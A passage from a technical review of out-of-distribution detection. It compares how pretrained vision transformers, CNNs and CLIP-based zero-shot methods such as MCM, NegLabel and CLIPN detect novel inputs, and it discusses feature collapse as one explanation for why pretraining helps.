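| ResNet-50 + ViT | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| DINO ViT, pretrained without labels | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of convolutional ResNets, here pretrained on ImageNet-21k like the ViT. The larger BiT model was slightly more accurate than the plain ViT, but its Mahalanobis AUROC was more than five points lower, so accuracy on the task can't explain the difference. Attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an image, can't fully explain it either, because MLP-Mixer has no attention and came within a quarter of a point of the ViT.

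Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps architectures such as ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. But they did not train a ViT or an MLP-Mixer from scratch, so their table compares pretrained networks with each other and doesn't measure how much pretraining improved each one.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much of the same group, provides a rough baseline for the ResNets. A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 alone got an AUROC of 80.1% with MSP and 74.9% with the Mahalanobis distance. The smaller BiT model, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, was only one point better with MSP and seven points better with the Mahalanobis distance. The two networks differ in size and design, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that pretraining on a large labelled collection is not enough by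 itself to produce the near-OOD gain.

BiT's weakness on CIFAR is more likely to reflect its older design and training recipe than convolution itself. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared transformers with BiT and with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional family that borrows many design choices and training methods from transformers. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on the 1,000-class ImageNet. The convolutional networks and transformers did equally well at detecting images from 200 other classes. Pinto and colleagues also point out that some earlier comparisons had set pretrained transformers against convolutional networks trained from scratch. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) found a similar result on medical images, where a ConvNeXt beat two transformers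 on more metrics than it lost, while a ResNet-50 did considerably worse than the ConvNeXt.

Labels in pretraining seem to have mattered too. The DINO transformer had an AUROC of 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for a supervised ViT whose fine-tuning was stopped early to roughly match DINO's accuracy. The two pretraining methods also differ in other ways, so the four-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of labels. DINO's Mahalanobis result still beat the earlier record of 85%, but its MSP result of 81.3% was barely above the 80.1% of the Wide ResNet trained from scratch.

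The size of the gain also depends on the detection score. MSP beat the Mahalanobis distance by five points on the Wide ResNet trained from scratch, but the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP by almost four on the pretrained ViT. *GradPCA* (2025) reports the same pattern with other networks and OOD sets. Scores such as the Mahalanobis distance did well on the features of a BiT model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, while confidence scores were close to the best methods on a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. A comparison that uses only MSP therefore tends to understate the benefit of pretraining, and one that uses only the Mahalanobis distance may overstate it.

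The Mahalanobis distance works much better on some pretrained networks than on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces this to large variations in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the method's assumption that every class has the same Gaussian spread. Scaling each vector to length 1 consistently improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance across 44 models. This correction might remove part of BiT's deficit in the table, though BiT's MSP results were also poor.

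The choice of score still matters with recent encoders. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) tests 38 pretrained models with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and averages the AUROC over six OOD sets. A large CLIP model scored 81.9% with MSP and 94.8% with the normalised Mahalanobis distance. For a DINOv2 model the same two scores were nearly equal, at 91.3% and 92.1%, but adding information about how the features change along their path through the network raised the second to 97.9%. (These averages cover several kinds of novelty, so they can't be set beside the 96% for CIFAR-10 alone.)

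### Why the Mahalanobis distance can miss close novelties

The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations over every direction in feature space, so ordinary variation can hide a near-OOD input that differs from the in-distribution data in only a few directions.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. Two ID classes have centres at −1 and +1 along the first axis, and the OOD points have centres at −3 and +3. The noise is the same for ID and OOD points, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on every axis. Each OOD centre is 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest ID centre, which adds an average of $8^2=64$ to an OOD point's squared distance. This does not fully separate the two groups, because an ID point's squared distance is a sum of 1,024 random terms, with a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45. The difference in squared distance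 between a random OOD point and a random ID point has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of about 66, so the AUROC should be about $\Phi(64/66)\approx83\%$. The simulation gave 83.1%.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the label-free distance from the class-wise one ($s_{\text{class}}-s_{\text{global}}$, with $\lambda=0$). On an axis that doesn't distinguish the classes, the two distances are almost identical, so they cancel. In the simulation, this raised the AUROC to 100%.

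Real features showed a similar problem. In the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 images stood out only along the 120 directions in which the features varied most. Podolskiy and colleagues had found the reverse for user requests, where OOD queries stood out in the directions in which the ID features hardly varied. Using the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%. The label-free distance alone gave an AUROC of only 52.9%, close to chance, which is one reason the label-free results of Barkley and colleagues with newer frozen encoders are interesting.

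Pretrained features that have not yet adapted to the task are especially prone to this, presumably because they describe many things unrelated to the task's classes. Without fine-tuning, the ViT had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 67.2% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, worse than the Wide ResNet trained from scratch. The relative distance raised it to 79.9%. After fine-tuning, the ordinary distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%, so the correction no longer helped. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had removed most of the irrelevant features. The near-OOD gain on CIFAR thus came from pretraining and fine-tuning together, at least for this model and these scores.

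### Unknown bacteria

Fort and colleagues' other near-OOD test used DNA. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) built the benchmark in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* because a classifier of known bacteria will inevitably receive sequences from unknown ones. By the estimates they cite, 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet identified. The ID data come from ten bacterial classes known before 2011. The OOD data come from 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, used for validation, and 60 discovered after 2016, used for testing. Each input is a string of 250 letters (A, C, G or T).

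The baseline was a small convolutional network trained from scratch. Fort and colleagues replaced it with a six-layer transformer, pretrained it to fill in hidden letters, and fine-tuned it to classify the ten known classes. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 64.8% to 77.5% and the MSP AUROC from 65.8% to 73.5%.

The transformer was pretrained on the ID training sequences without their labels and on the unlabelled validation data, not on a large general dataset. The validation data included DNA from 60 OOD classes of bacteria, but none from the OOD classes used for testing. The experiment also didn't include a transformer without pretraining, so it can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture.

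The 77.5% also depends on when fine-tuning stops. Fort and colleagues used the validation OOD data to choose the best point in training for each score. In the 2021 follow-up by Ren and colleagues, the Mahalanobis AUROC peaked at 77.5% early in fine-tuning, when the classifier's test accuracy was 84.0%, and fell to 55.9% by the end, when accuracy was 89.8%. Training the classifier to full accuracy would therefore have left the Mahalanobis detector little better than chance. MSP and the relative distance both ended at 72.0%, compared with 66.5% and 69.0%, respectively, for the convolutional network, so a gain of three to six points is a safer estimate than thirteen.

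The earlier benchmark paper also contained a stronger baseline than the convolutional classifier. Ren and colleagues had trained one generative model on the ID sequences and a second on copies with random mutations. Both models capture general properties of the DNA, such as the share of G and C letters, but only the first captures the finer patterns of the known classes. The ratio of the two likelihoods cancels the general part:

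$$\text{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the first model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the second. This score reached an AUROC of 75.5% without large-scale pretraining, only two points below the transformer's best result. It too relied on validation OOD data for tuning.

None of these detectors would be much use as an alarm. Even at its best, the transformer wrongly flagged 68% of sequences from known bacteria when set to catch 95% of sequences from unknown ones.

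### A few known outliers

In some applications, people will have already met a few of the novel inputs they want to catch. Outlier exposure means giving the detector such examples in advance. The original version used a large collection of outliers, whereas Fort and colleagues tried between one and 100 per OOD class. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a pretrained encoder, optionally fine-tuned on the $K$ ID classes, and compute features for the ID training data and for a few examples from each of $O$ outlier classes.
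2. Set up a small classifier on these features with $K+O$ outputs. For images it is linear; for DNA it has one hidden layer. The encoder itself no longer changes.
3. Train the classifier, repeating the outliers so that all classes have about equal weight. With 50,000 CIFAR-100 images in 100 classes and one image from each of ten outlier classes, each outlier counts $\frac{50{,}000}{10}\times\frac{10}{100}=500$ times, which matches the 500 images in each ID class.
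4. For a new input, add up the probabilities of the $K$ ID classes. A low total means that the input is probably novel:

$$s_{\text{OE}}(x)=-\sum_{c=1}^{K}p(c\mid x)$$

If the outliers have no class labels, they can all go into a single extra class.

The table gives the AUROC in percent for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, using the transformer with a ResNet-50 in front.

| Known outliers per class | Frozen encoder | Encoder fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
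|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 92.9 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 99.7 |

Ten outlier images, one from each CIFAR-10 class, raised the fine-tuned encoder's score from 96.2% to 98.7%. The frozen encoder needed more than ten images per class to match what the fine-tuned one achieved with none. This is probably because fine-tuning gathers each class into a tight cluster, so a single example shows roughly where the rest of its class will fall. Labels for the outliers also mattered less after fine-tuning.

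On the bacterial DNA, the fine-tuned encoder reached an AUROC of 84.4% when given one sequence from each of the 60 test classes, with all outliers grouped into a single class. With 100 sequences per class and separate labels, it reached 88.5%. The frozen encoder reached 82.2% with the same data.

These detectors were given an example of every class that later appeared as novel, so the results measure how well they recognise known outlier classes. That ability is useful in a system that people regularly retrain on the outliers they find, but the results don't show that the detector would catch an eleventh unfamiliar class. Fort and colleagues describe pretrained transformers as particularly well suited to learning from example outliers, although they did not try this method on a network trained from scratch. In a further experiment, they gave an image-text model only the names of the outlier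 classes.

Outliers from unrelated sources can help too. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) treated one image class as normal and all others as anomalies. On ImageNet, an ordinary classifier needed only 256 random natural images as outliers to beat the best earlier method, and a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3%. It needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes, and random natural images were not very informative for subtle anomalies such as defects in manufactured parts. Near-OOD detection for a task like CIFAR-100 has both difficulties, with a hundred varied ID classes and novelties that differ only slightly from them. Random outliers would therefore probably help less there than examples of the novel classes.

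## How can an image-text model recognise novelty from class names alone?

The detectors described so far needed examples from the task, either to train a classifier or to measure distances from known data. A detector built on an image-text model such as CLIP needs only the names of the classes, and it scores each new picture by how well the picture matches those names. Researchers call this zero-shot OOD detection.

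### From captions to class prototypes

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a feature vector $h$, and the other turns a text into a vector $e$ of the same length. Training uses batches of $N$ captioned images. For image $i$, the loss compares its own caption with every caption in the batch:

$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h_i,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(h_i,e_j)/\tau}}$$

The cosine measures how close two vectors are in direction, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in cosine matters. A symmetric term compares each caption with all the images. After training, the vectors for a photograph of a cat and the sentence "a photo of a cat" point in roughly the same direction, even if that pair never occurred in the training data.

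Class names can therefore replace training images. The user puts each of the $K$ names into a template such as "this is a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each result into a vector $e_c$. This vector acts as a class prototype, much as the class mean $\mu_c$ does in the Mahalanobis distance. CLIP assigns an image to the class with the highest similarity $s_c(x)=\cos(h,e_c)$.

Like any ordinary classifier, this one always picks some class, so it may label a tree a bird if "bird" is the nearest name on the list. The similarities vary little, so a detector has to find novelty within a narrow range. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives typical values of about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair.

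### Adding the names of expected outliers

Fort and colleagues had used example images of outliers with other networks, but with CLIP they tried using only the outliers' names. They gave it the names of the $K$ ID classes and of $O$ expected outlier classes, applied the softmax to the image's similarities to all $K+O$ names, and scored each image by the total probability of the ID classes, as before. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

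| ID data | OOD data | ID names only | ID and outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.90 | 99.95 |

With only the CIFAR-100 names, CLIP was worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images than the Wide ResNet trained from scratch, which had 80.1% with MSP. This is probably because a picture of a deer has to match something on the list, and "cattle" is fairly close. Once "deer" is also on the list, most of the probability moves to it. For house numbers, adding the word "number" was enough.

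The two results of 94.68% are identical because they come from the same experiment, with the same 110 names. The total for one set of names is one minus the total for the other, so the AUROC is the same in both directions.

This method assumes that the user knows the name of every novel class in advance, or at least a word that covers them all. The task then becomes ordinary classification into 110 classes, followed by a check of which list the answer came from. As with example images of outliers, the result does not show how the detector would handle an unlisted class.

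### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a score that needs only the ID names. Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) is the highest softmax probability over those names:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_c\frac{e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

A low value indicates novelty. The formula is the same as for MSP, but cosine similarities replace the logits of a trained classifier. The temperature matters a great deal because these similarities are so close together.

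Suppose that a task has three classes. The table gives made-up similarities for four images, with the resulting scores at two temperatures.

| Image | Similarities | MCM, $\tau=1$ | MCM, $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one clear match | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.356 | 1.00 |
| Novel, no clear match | 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.337 | 0.67 |
| Familiar, two similar classes | 0.30, 0.29, 0.20 | 0.345 | 0.73 |
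| Novel, one name a little closer | 0.24, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.342 | 0.96 |

In the top two rows, both temperatures put the two images in the right order. The lower temperature widens the gap between them from 0.02 to 0.33, but AUROC depends only on the order. In the bottom two rows, the temperature changes the order. At $\tau=0.01$, the familiar image scores lower than the novel one because the softmax splits its probability between two similar classes. At $\tau=1$, the familiar image scores slightly higher, as it should.

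An approximation shows why. When the similarities differ by much less than $\tau$, each exponential is nearly linear, which gives

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)\approx\frac1K\Big(1+\frac{s_{\max}(x)-\bar s(x)}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity to all $K$ names. At $\tau=1$, MCM therefore ranks images almost exactly by how far the best match rises above the average match. A single close rival barely affects the average when there are hundreds of classes. At $\tau=0.01$, the score depends mostly on how far the best match rises above its nearest rivals, which is a poor guide to novelty in a task with many similar classes, such as breeds of dog.

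Ming and colleagues use $\tau=1$ in nearly all their experiments. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and pictures from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, as OOD data, it reduced the share of missed OOD images by 22.6 percentage points compared with the plain maximum similarity. Raising $\tau$ to 10 made little difference, as the approximation would predict. ("Missed" in this section always means accepted at a threshold that also accepts 95% of ID images.)

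They also prove a theorem about the benefit of the softmax. It assumes that a novel image is about equally similar to all the names other than its best match. More exactly, its second-highest similarity $s_{(2)}$ must exceed the average of all the similarities except the highest by less than some small $\delta$. The softmax then cannot increase the share of missed OOD images as long as the temperature exceeds

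$$T=\frac{\lambda(K-1)\,(\lambda_0+\delta-s_{(2)})}{K\lambda-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the detection threshold with the softmax and $\lambda_0$ is the threshold without it. Ming and colleagues read approximate values off their plots for the experiment above ($K=100$, $\lambda=0.011$, $\lambda_0=0.26$, $\delta=0.03$, $s_{(2)}=0.23$), get $T\approx0.65$, and conclude that using the softmax with $\tau=1$ is provably better than omitting it.

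That check is fragile because the denominator is only 0.1, so a small rounding error in $\lambda$ changes the result a lot. A threshold of 0.0105, which also rounds to 0.011, gives $T\approx1.25$, and the guarantee would no longer cover $\tau=1$. The theorem also doesn't compare one temperature with another. It seems best to use the theorem to explain why the softmax can help, and to rely on the experiments for whether it does.

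### Results on ImageNet

The standard test uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as ID data. The OOD images come from iNaturalist, two scene collections (SUN and Places), and a texture collection. The table gives Ming and colleagues' averages over these four OOD datasets, in percent. CLIP-B is a smaller version of the model, and CLIP-L is a larger one.

| Detector | Trained on ImageNet labels? | AUROC | OOD missed |
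|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, CLIP-B | No | 90.8 | 42.7 |
| MCM, CLIP-L | No | 91.5 | 38.2 |
| Fully fine-tuned ViT-L, method of Fort and colleagues | Yes | 89.0 | 43.7 |
| Linear probe on CLIP-L, MSP | Yes | 85.7 | 53.7 |
| Linear probe on CLIP-L, energy | Yes | 93.5 | 29.4 |

Using class names alone, CLIP detected novel images about as well as a vision transformer trained on more than a million labelled images. But a user who has labels can do better by training a linear classifier on the same CLIP encoder and using the energy score. The linear classifier was also more accurate on the ImageNet classes, at 84.1% against 73.3% with class names alone.

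The energy score works well with the linear probe but badly with class names. Jiang and colleagues found that it missed 82% of OOD images when computed from CLIP's similarities to the ImageNet names, about twice as many as MCM. Energy depends on the overall level of the similarities, but CLIP is trained to make an image more similar to its own caption than to the others, whatever that level is.

MCM also did much better than a Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features, which had an average AUROC of 73.1% on ImageNet. The image features might do better with Müller and Hein's correction for the varying length of feature vectors, which came after this experiment.

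Novelty is much harder to detect when the user names many varied classes, because one of the names is then more likely to fit a novel image fairly well. Tested on the same four OOD collections, MCM missed 0.1% of the OOD images when the ID classes were car models, 1.7% when they were pet breeds, 2.6% when they were 20 ImageNet classes and 32.6% when they were 100 ImageNet classes.

Prompt wording matters less. Averaging the text vectors from five templates, such as "a blurry photo of a cat" and "a photo of many cats", reduced CLIP-L's misses from 38.2% to 35.2%. A set of 80 templates did slightly worse than the five.

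Class names alone cannot determine the threshold for calling an image novel. "Zero-shot" describes only how images are ranked by novelty, and an operator who wants a known false-alarm rate still has to collect some images from the known classes.

### What more information buys

Later methods add to CLIP and the class names. The table compares their average results on the ImageNet test, again in percent, using the same size of image encoder (CLIP-B/16).

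| Method | What it needs besides CLIP and the ID names | AUROC | OOD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | A trained generator of candidate labels | 81.8 | 85.2 |
| MCM | Nothing | 90.8 | 43.9 |
| GL-MCM | Features of separate image regions | 91.5 | 35.3 |
| CMA | Neutral sentences | 93.1 | 32.8 |
| CLIPN | A second text encoder, trained on captioned images | 93.1 | 31.1 |
| NegLabel | 10,000 words from a dictionary | 94.2 | 25.4 |

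The figures for ZOC, MCM, CLIPN and NegLabel come from Jiang and colleagues, and those for GL-MCM and CMA come from the papers that introduced them. All three papers also tested MCM, and their results for it differ by little more than one point, so the comparison is reasonably fair. All the results date from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show the best performance available today.

### Guessing the names of the unknown

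ZOC and NegLabel both try to get the benefit of outlier names without knowing the outliers.

ZOC, from 2022, uses a text decoder trained on top of CLIP's image encoder to generate candidate labels for each picture, then adds them to the list of ID names. The approach depends on the quality of the generated labels. Ming and colleagues object that a candidate can overlap with an ID class, which lowers the ID probability of a familiar image. Jiang and colleagues add that with 1,000 ID classes the generator may produce no useful candidates, which would explain why ZOC missed 85% of OOD images.

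NegLabel uses the same large collection of words for every picture. Jiang and colleagues take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a lexical database, and proceed as follows:

1. Compute the similarity between each candidate word and every ID name, using the text encoder alone.
2. Measure how far the word lies from the ID names. The measure is the 5th percentile of its distances to them, so that one unusual ID name can't rule out a good word.
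3. Keep the 10,000 words that lie furthest away. These are the negative labels.
4. Compare the image with the ID names and the negative labels, and compute the share of the total that belongs to the ID names:

$$S_{\text{Neg}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{c=1}^{K}e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K}e^{s_c(x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\tilde s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tilde s_j$ is the similarity to negative label $j$. In practice, the method divides the 10,000 words into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores, so that a chance match with one word affects only one group's score.

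The temperature of 0.01 would cause trouble for MCM, but it causes less here because the numerator adds up all the ID names. A husky that looks equally like a husky and a malamute is not penalised, since both names count as familiar. The familiar image from the earlier example, with similarities 0.30, 0.29 and 0.20, scores almost exactly 1 against 100 negative labels whose similarities are all 0.15. The novel image, with similarities 0.24, 0.20 and 0.20, scores about 0.02 if one of the negative labels describes it well, with a similarity of 0.28.

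Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a large vocabulary of negative labels with a simplified model. In this model, an ID image matches each label with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a slightly higher probability $p_2$, independently for each label. With $p_1=0.010$ and $p_2=0.015$, a vocabulary of 1,000 labels gives an average of 10 matches for an ID image and 15 for an OOD image, but the counts vary enough that the AUROC is only about 84%. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 150, and the AUROC exceeds 99.9%.

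With real words, adding more helps only up to a point. The AUROC on ImageNet rose from 91.6% with 1,000 words to 94.2% with 10,000, but fell to 92.7% with 50,000. The extra words are closer to the ID names, and many are redundant. Choosing 10,000 words carefully rather than at random raised the AUROC by only 2.2 points, and the 92.0% from random words was still higher than MCM's.

NegLabel's lead over CLIPN comes mostly from one dataset, iNaturalist, where NegLabel missed only 1.9% of the pictures and CLIPN missed 23.9%. On the other three datasets, each method missed about 33% on average. The iNaturalist pictures in this test show plants, and WordNet contains many plant names, so NegLabel probably had words close to the correct labels. It would presumably help less with novel classes that WordNet covers less well.

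Language models can also supply the words. *NegAS* (2026) uses one for object detection, the task of locating and labelling the separate objects in a picture. It prompts a large language model with the ID categories to produce candidate negative labels, then compares each candidate with every ID label in the text encoder's feature space. The candidates should be more relevant than words from a dictionary, but the method again depends on the ability to predict what might appear.

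### Negation and neutral sentences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, tested a seemingly simpler approach, using prompts such as "a photo without a dog". CLIP failed to match these prompts correctly to pictures of dogs and cats, probably because captions rarely mention what a picture does not show.

CLIPN therefore adds a second text encoder for negated texts. It starts as a copy of CLIP's own text encoder and trains on captioned images, while the rest of CLIP stays frozen. For image $i$ and the negation of caption $j$, with features $g_j^{\text{no}}$, the probability that the negation holds is

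$$p_{ij}^{\text{no}}=\frac{e^{\langle h_i,g_j^{\text{no}}\rangle/\tau}}{e^{\langle h_i,g_j\rangle/\tau}+e^{\langle h_i,g_j^{\text{no}}\rangle/\tau}}$$

where $g_j$ are the features of the ordinary caption. Training pushes this probability towards 0 when the caption belongs to the image and towards 1 when it belongs to a different one. An additional loss pushes each caption and its negation apart.

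Wang and colleagues offer two rules for using the result. Suppose the classes are cow, cat and dog, and the picture shows a wolf. The ordinary probabilities might be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, so MCM would classify the picture as a dog with high confidence. The probabilities of "no cow", "no cat" and "no dog" might be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. The first rule uses only the top class, dog, and flags the picture as novel because the probability of "no dog" is above one half. The second rule multiplies each class probability by the probability that its negation is false, which gives 0.005, 0.005 and 0.27, and assigns the remaining 0.72 to an extra class for novel inputs. This rule also flags the picture, since the extra class has the largest value.

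Neither rule needs a threshold, which is an advantage for a user with no images at all, although such a user also has no control over the rate of false alarms. The price is the extra training. The survey by Miyai and colleagues notes that CLIPN's second encoder has to learn from CC-3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, but that once trained it works across many domains and performs comparably to methods that use a few labelled ID images. (The comparison with NegLabel has a complication, since Wang and colleagues built CLIPN on a CLIP model trained on a different image collection, Laion-2B.)

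*Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that takes less compute. Its method, CMA, adds sentences that could describe almost any picture, such as "a photo of a thing in the world". These sentences, called agents, enter the denominator of the softmax but can't be the best match. A picture of a cat remains closest to "cat", but a picture that fits none of the ID names tends to be closer to an agent, which lowers its score.

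CMA uses as many neutral sentences as ID classes, and a temperature of 1. By the same approximation as for MCM, its score depends on how far the best match exceeds the average match, with names and neutral sentences weighted equally. The neutral sentences thus provide a baseline for how well the picture matches text in general.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, the average share of missed OOD images differed by 20 percentage points between the best and worst sentences. "A large photo of the scene we live in" did poorly overall but was the best choice for the SUN scenes. Without OOD images to test on, an operator can't tell which sentence will suit the novelties that arrive, so the 32.8% in the table may be optimistic for a new task.

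### Several objects in one picture

Most of ImageNet's "stretcher" pictures also contain people. CLIP's usual image feature mixes everything in the picture, so a small in-distribution object contributes little to it. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that MCM rejected some in-distribution pictures for this reason, such as one with a small cradle.

Their method also uses the features of separate regions. For this size of CLIP, the image encoder produces a 14 × 14 grid of features before it combines them, and each one can be projected into the space shared with text. GL-MCM computes the softmax over the ID names for every region, takes the highest probability anywhere in the picture, and adds it to the ordinary score:

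$$S_{\text{GL}}(x)=S_{\text{MCM}}(x)+\lambda\max_{c,i}\frac{e^{s_c(x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $x_i$ is region $i$, and $\lambda$ is now a weight. On ImageNet, the regional score alone missed 73.6% of OOD images, because no single region shows the whole of a large object, while the combined score missed 35.3%. Lowering the temperature of the regional score from 1 to 0.01 raised the combined score's miss rate to 50.7%, which agrees with the argument above for a high temperature.

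The researchers also built tests from COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday scenes. Every ID picture in these tests contains objects from one ID class and at least one OOD class. On COCO, MCM missed 74.0% of OOD images and GL-MCM missed 62.2%. On Pascal VOC, MCM missed 38.9% and GL-MCM missed 31.1%. Replacing CLIP's regional features with those of a model built for segmentation reduced the misses on Pascal VOC to 16.3%, while CLIPN missed 21.8%.

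Whether such pictures should count as familiar depends on the application. Someone sorting photographs by subject can still file a picture of a stretcher with people around it under "stretcher". But a self-driving car must notice an unknown object beside a known one, and a score that accepts any picture containing a familiar object would miss it. Users of GL-MCM can lower $\lambda$ to favour pictures that one ID object dominates, but a score for the whole picture still can't locate the unknown object. Detecting novelty object by object, as *NegAS* does, seems better suited to driving.

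### Close classes and awkward names

A model can use class names to separate some classes that look alike. Ming and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes as ID data and 20 similar classes as OOD data, with pairs such as dog and wolf. MCM missed 5.0% of the OOD images, compared with 9.4% for a linear probe with MSP and 78.3% for the Mahalanobis distance on image features.

Detection is worse when the list of ID classes is longer. Jiang and colleagues compared ImageNet-10, whose classes imitate those of CIFAR-10, with a set of 100 ImageNet classes. With the ten classes as ID data, MCM missed 2.5% of the OOD images. With the 100 classes as ID data, it missed 60.0%, and NegLabel missed 40.2%. NegLabel is particularly weak on new classes that are similar to the ID classes, because it deliberately discards words close to the ID names. If "dog" is an ID class, NegLabel will probably discard "wolf".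 Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in CMA, whose neutral sentences do little to help detect OOD images that closely resemble an ID class.

Shared backgrounds caused fewer problems. In one test, the ID images show birds on land or water, and the OOD images show the same backgrounds without birds, for example with a boat. MCM missed 5.9% of the OOD images and a linear probe with MSP missed 39.6%, presumably because the probe had learned to rely on the background when it was trained on the bird pictures. But the Mahalanobis distance missed only 2.2%, so class names aren't always better than image features.

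All these methods also depend on how the class names are worded, and CLIP's similarities reflect more than meaning. Lee and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 pictures with meaningless placeholder texts such as "xx xx" and found that longer texts got higher similarities. Many cat pictures also matched "white cat" or "black cat" better than "a cat". A class name that is long or includes a colour might therefore get high similarities with novel pictures for reasons unrelated to their content, which would especially affect a score based on the best match.

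Ambiguous names cause a different problem. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If the user enters "crane" for both, the two classes have identical prototypes, and at a temperature of 0.01 no picture of either can have a top probability above 0.5. At a temperature of 1, or with NegLabel's sum over all ID names, the duplicate does little harm to detection, but CLIP still can't tell the two classes apart. A fuller name, such as "construction crane" for the machine, would fix both problems.

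A concept that the text encoder barely represents is harder to repair. An internal product code or the name of a newly discovered bacterium probably appears in few captions or none, so its prototype may be far from the right images. Poor classification accuracy should give some warning of this. When Jiang and colleagues used altered versions of ImageNet as ID data, MCM's detection worsened along with CLIP's accuracy on the named classes, while NegLabel, which treats the ID names as one group, declined less. Measuring that accuracy requires labelled images from the task, which could also be used to train a linear probe.

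## Why would pretraining make novelty easier to detect?

There are three main explanations. A pretrained network may keep information that a network trained from scratch discards. Its features may be arranged in a way that suits simple distance scores. Or it may already have learned the classes that a benchmark presents as novel. All three could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about which novel inputs a pretrained model should detect.

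### Information that a classifier discards

A classifier needs only the features that separate its own classes. Suppose a network must tell cats from trucks, and each picture has two measurable properties: how furry the object looks and how long its muzzle is compared with a cat's. Cats are centred at (2, 0) and trucks at (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both properties. A picture of a dog then appears at (2, 3).

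Fur alone separates cats from trucks, so the network can ignore muzzles without losing accuracy. If it does, the dog's only remaining feature is its fur value of 2, which is exactly the centre of the cat class. Its Mahalanobis distance is 0, and any score computed from that feature is the same for the dog as for a typical cat. A network that kept both features would put the dog at a squared distance of $3^2/0.5^2=36$, or six standard deviations from the average cat.

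Something similar happens in practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It reached about 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

This is usually called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two clusters of points in a plane. A network trained to separate the clusters mapped the plane onto a single line, which put a point that had been far from both clusters on top of one of them.

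Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process (a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data) on top of a network's features. Its training loss includes the term $\log|K+\sigma^2I|$, where $K$ contains the similarity between the features of each pair of training examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This term gets smaller as the features become more alike, so minimizing the loss encourages them to collapse together. An ordinary classifier's loss has no such term, but it doesn't prevent collapse either.

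One remedy is to force the network to roughly preserve distances between inputs:

$$L_1\,d(x,x')\le\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert\le L_2\,d(x,x')$$

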